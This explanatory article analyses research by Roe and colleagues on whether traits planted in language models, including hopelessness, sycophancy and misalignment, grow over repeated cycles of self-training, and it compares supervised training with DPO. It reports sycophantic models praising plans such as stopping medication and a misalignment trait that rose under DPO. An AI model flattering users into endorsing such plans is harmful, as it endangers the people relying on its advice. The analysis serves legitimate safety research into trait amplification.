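4. The researchers repeated the third step for several cycles.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated answers to 12 questions per trait for trait strength and coherence, each from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, at any point from cycle 4 on, its trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

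One high reading is enough to meet this definition, even if the score later falls. Guo and colleagues also restarted from the same weights in every generation, and in Llama 2 their measure of grammatical structure rose for three generations to a peak of 0.47, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

### Rare rises

In document training, 12 of 270 trials (4.4%) showed amplification: five for bliss, five for Nvidia and two for misalignment. The Nvidia score measures the trait only loosely, because the judge also gave credit for general caution. In the examples from Qwen3-32B, scores rose with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or fell with 50.

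Supervised fine-tuning was just as sensitive. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per cycle, but faded almost to zero by cycle 6 with 26 seed examples. Larger samples made the results steadier. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in other runs it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the supervised settings that had shown amplification. In some repeats they kept the original seed model and changed only the random seeds of the later cycles. In others they also retrained the seed model.

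| Trait | Amplified with the same seed model | Amplified with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, each model continuing from the last | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **Total** | **43 of 170** | **1 of 170** |

Results also varied between settings for the same trait. Sycophancy amplified in five of ten repeats of one setting and apparently in no other setting.

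Excluding hopelessness, only 7 of 110 repeats (6%) with the same seed model showed amplification. The researchers chose these settings because they had shown amplification once, so much of the original effect was probably luck. But hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 repeats, so something in those seed models made growth likely.

The result for retrained seed models, 1 in 170, is limited evidence. The hopelessness score rose steeply with the number of seed examples, passing 5 with 14 examples, 40 with 16, and 80 with 18. Because of this steep rise, a new random seed often produced a model that hardly showed the trait, and those runs provide little evidence about what happens to a trait once a model has it.

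### Chance, or a pull back to the initial model?

Sampling without regard to score from a skewed starting distribution would often make the trait decline, occasionally make it rise sharply, and give steadier results with larger samples, as in the earlier 30-sample example. But sampling alone would leave the average over all runs unchanged, so checking that average is a way to test this explanation.

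Suppose all 270 document runs had started at a score of 40. The 12 that amplified could have gained at most 60 points each. For the average to stay at 40, the other 258 could have lost no more than 2.8 points each on average (calculated here). A larger average loss would mean something besides neutral sampling was lowering the scores. Roe and colleagues plot each run's score at each cycle, so anyone with the underlying numbers could repeat this calculation with the real starting scores.

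The most obvious explanation for the trait fading is that every cycle restarts from a model that lacks it and has to relearn it from a small batch of text. If the model learns the trait imperfectly, its score moves back towards the initial model's.

Sampling and this pull can operate together. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes a model by Reali and Griffiths in which each learner combines a prior with a finite sample from the previous learner. In a simple version, a learner that sees the trait in *k* of *n* examples adopts the share

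(*k* + *am*)/(*n* + *a*),

where *m* is the share it expected beforehand and *a* is the number of examples its prior is worth. Let *m* be 2%, *a* be 10 and the trait's starting share be 40%. After six cycles, the expected share is 9% with 30 examples per cycle and 38% with 1,000 (calculated here). The strength of the prior is invented, but the pattern matches the experiment: small samples lose the trait and large ones keep it. Under neutral sampling, the expected share would be 40% in both cases, although individual runs would vary more with 30 examples.

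A trait that lasts 20 cycles may therefore still be fading slowly. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) argue that learners in a chain are eventually taught nothing they didn't already know, and prove that slightly lengthening each training session can prevent this.

Changing the sample size also changes the amount of training. Roe and colleagues used batches of two, so one pass through 30 examples gives 15 updates to the model and one pass through 1,000 gives 500. A model that receives few updates stays close to its initial weights. To separate this effect from sampling, researchers could repeat the same 30 examples until the number of updates reached 500. If the average over runs then held steady while individual runs still varied widely, too little training would explain the decline and sampling would explain the variation.

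Planted traits often decay, which is consistent with Ren and colleagues' theory. The theory predicts that self-training strengthens a model's prior biases. A trait planted with a couple of dozen examples isn't part of the initial model's prior, so restarting from that model should weaken it.

### A possible tipping point

Neither the pull nor neutral sampling easily explains why hopelessness rose in most repeats from the same seed model. In the original experiments, its score either reached 83 to 99 or collapsed. Continuing from the previous model instead of restarting hardly changed this pattern.

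The steep response to seed examples suggests a tipping point. If slightly more hopeless training text produces a much more hopeless model, scores above some level will tend to grow and scores below it will tend to fade. A rule that ignores the scores can create such a point, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean that anything favoured hopelessness. For example, suppose a model gives either a hopeless or an ordinary answer, and each cycle squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A hopeless share of 60% grows to 69% after one cycle and 84% after two, while a share of 40% shrinks to 31% and then 16%.

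Plotting each run's score against its score one cycle later would help to distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Average score one cycle later |
|---|---|
| Neutral sampling | The same |
| Pull towards the initial model | Closer to the initial model's score |
| Tipping point | Lower below the tipping point, higher above it |

Measurement error would have to be small, because noisy scores also create an apparent pull towards the average.

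Many of the runs in which the trait did rise ended in repetition. The lucky model wrote mostly strings of emojis, and one hopeless model apologised over and over. The sycophantic models stayed fluent but praised plans such as stopping medication. Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a partial safeguard, since a model this extreme is also less useful.

In the emoji and apology runs, the score rose while the text became less varied. Favouring probable text can cause this, as in the earlier example of a stock insult. Researchers could test this explanation by checking how much probability the seed model gave to the phrases that later came to dominate the text.

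### The scores behind the averages

The most important missing figures are the distributions of individual scores. An average of about 40 could mean that every answer scores 40, or that 40% of answers score 100 and the rest score 1. The two cases lead to very different forecasts of the effect of sampling.

If every answer scores 40, drawing 30 of them at random can't change the average. If each answer scores either 0 or 100 and the average is still 40, one draw typically changes the average by about 9 points and six cycles change it by about 21. Roughly a quarter of runs would then be at least 15 points higher at cycle 6 by chance alone (calculated here). The 12 rises in 270 trials would therefore be surprisingly many if the answers had identical scores but might be surprisingly few if they all scored 0 or 100, although the trials varied in sample size and starting score.

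The distributions would also show how reliable the averages are. With all-or-nothing scores and one answer to each of the 12 questions, the standard error would be about 14 points, nearly as large as the threshold for amplification. More answers per question would reduce this error, but estimating a rare tail would take far more data.

Scores for the training texts would be even more useful for finding the cause. The gap between a model's usual output and the 30 texts drawn from it measures sampling error. The gap between those texts and the next model's output measures what training lost or added. If the next model consistently scored lower than its training texts, lossy imitation would explain the decay, but if that gap averaged zero, sampling would be the better explanation.

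### Continual preference training

With DPO, Roe and colleagues found a much more dependable rise. They planted four of the traits in Qwen3-4B-Instruct using 100 pairs of answers, and then continued from one model to the next. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. For a chosen answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected answer *y*<sup>−</sup>, training minimises

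−log σ(β[log(π(*y*<sup>+</sup>)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>)) − log(π(*y*<sup>−</sup>)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>))]).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a fixed reference model, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference, which in these experiments was the model that started the cycle.

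The lucky trait rose in every run with 80, 120 or 160 pairs per cycle, across values of β from 0.025 to 0.4. Bliss also rose strongly, while misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment only slightly.

Loss of rare outputs explains this poorly. In the lucky and bliss runs, the early models scored about the same as the initial model, which rarely showed the trait. Losing rare outputs would have removed what little of the trait there was.

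Directional pressure explains the rise better, even though nobody chose answers by their trait scores. When the latest model gives two answers the same probability but only one shows the planted trait, the initial model will usually give that one a lower probability, and DPO will then favour it. Training therefore treats equally probable answers differently depending on whether they show the trait. The planted trait determines the direction of the drift, so a gloomy seed should make the model increasingly gloomy, just as a lucky seed makes it increasingly optimistic.

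Roe and colleagues also took the rejected answers from the model two cycles earlier instead of the initial model, and the lucky trait still rose. They expect a trait to grow whenever the model writing the rejected answers shows less of it than the model writing the chosen answers. Real users might create the same pressure by consistently preferring agreeable replies.

### Token diversity and the spread of a trait

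The researchers also measured whether the outputs became less varied, using the branching factor that Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, propose as a gauge of how tightly a model concentrates its probability. It is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If *H* is the entropy of the model's possible answers, a measure of their unpredictability, and *N* is their length in tokens, then

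branching factor = exp(*H*/*N*).

A model that always chooses between four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4.

In the lucky runs with at least 80 pairs, the branching factor at first rose along with the trait. In three runs with low β and many pairs, the branching factor and coherence both fell, the branching factor sharply, after cycle 2 or 3. The trait therefore began to grow before the branching factor fell, which is evidence against the idea that a collapse onto a few stock answers started the growth.

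But a wider choice of tokens doesn't imply a wider spread of trait scores. If a model chooses between two equally likely words at every step and every resulting answer scores 100 for luck, its branching factor is 2 but its scores don't vary. If it gives one of two fixed 50-token replies, one scoring 100 and the other 1, its branching factor is 1.01 but its scores are as spread out as the scale allows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats two wordings of one meaning as different outputs.

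The spread of trait scores must shrink if the trait becomes nearly universal. On a scale from 1 to 100, scores with a mean of 95 can't have a standard deviation above 22, compared with almost 50 when the mean is in the middle. The directional pressure would then cause the contraction, and the branching factor could fail to reflect it at all.

The measurements should also be read with some caution. Roe and colleagues sampled five answers per question, whereas Yang and colleagues used 50 and found that estimates kept rising as the number of answers grew from 4 to 64. The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, so a change in answer length can change the average even if variety at each position stays the same.

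Results from a separate set of models give some independent support for the early rise. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35 and ordinary DPO cut it further to 2.17, but repeated DPO avoided part of this loss. They suggest that fresh answers and an updated reference expose the model to outputs that a fixed set of pairs would miss.

### Why restarting stops the rise

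When Roe and colleagues restarted every DPO cycle from the initial model, the rise mostly disappeared. The chosen answers still came from the previous model, so the preference was still there, but restarting stopped it from accumulating.

Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the initial model's answers (odds of 1 to 9) and one cycle of training can double those odds. If each cycle continues training the previous model, the odds can reach 64 to 9 after six cycles, or 88% of answers. If each cycle restarts from the initial model, the odds never exceed 2 to 9, or 18%.

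This explanation depends on each cycle being short. With unlimited data and training, the DPO loss is lowest when the new model's probability for an answer is proportional to

π<sub>ref</sub> × (π<sub>chosen</sub>/π<sub>rejected</sub>)<sup>1/β</sup>,

where π<sub>chosen</sub> and π<sub>rejected</sub> are the answer's probabilities under the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. Even after a restart, with β at 0.4, a previous model at 18% would then produce a new one at 39% (calculated here). So restarting wouldn't stop the trait from growing if training could reach this optimum. In the experiment, the one restarted configuration that did show amplification combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

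Restarting also resets both the weights and the reference model, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that a moving reference can carry errors from one round into the next. A run that kept the latest weights but held the reference at the initial model would show which matters more. A moving reference also doesn't always produce a steady rise. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that repeated DPO can cycle without settling if preferences are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

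Continuing from the previous model isn't enough to amplify the trait either. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they continued document training this way. Imitation trains the next model to match the trait's current strength, while DPO rewards moving further from the initial model.

### How far the results extend

Roe and colleagues used small training sets, single questions without follow-up, and only two model families. They also observed that their open-ended requests for advice seemed to make amplification more likely, because these leave room for many traits to appear. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

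As a precaution, the researchers recommend limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another. Restarting also discards useful changes from earlier rounds unless developers train them in again. The researchers propose testing a compromise that alternates rounds of DPO with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset. To show that this counteracts the pressure towards the trait, the test would need to track individual trait scores as well as their average, because the curated data could lower the average by adding ordinary answers while the trait kept growing in the rest.
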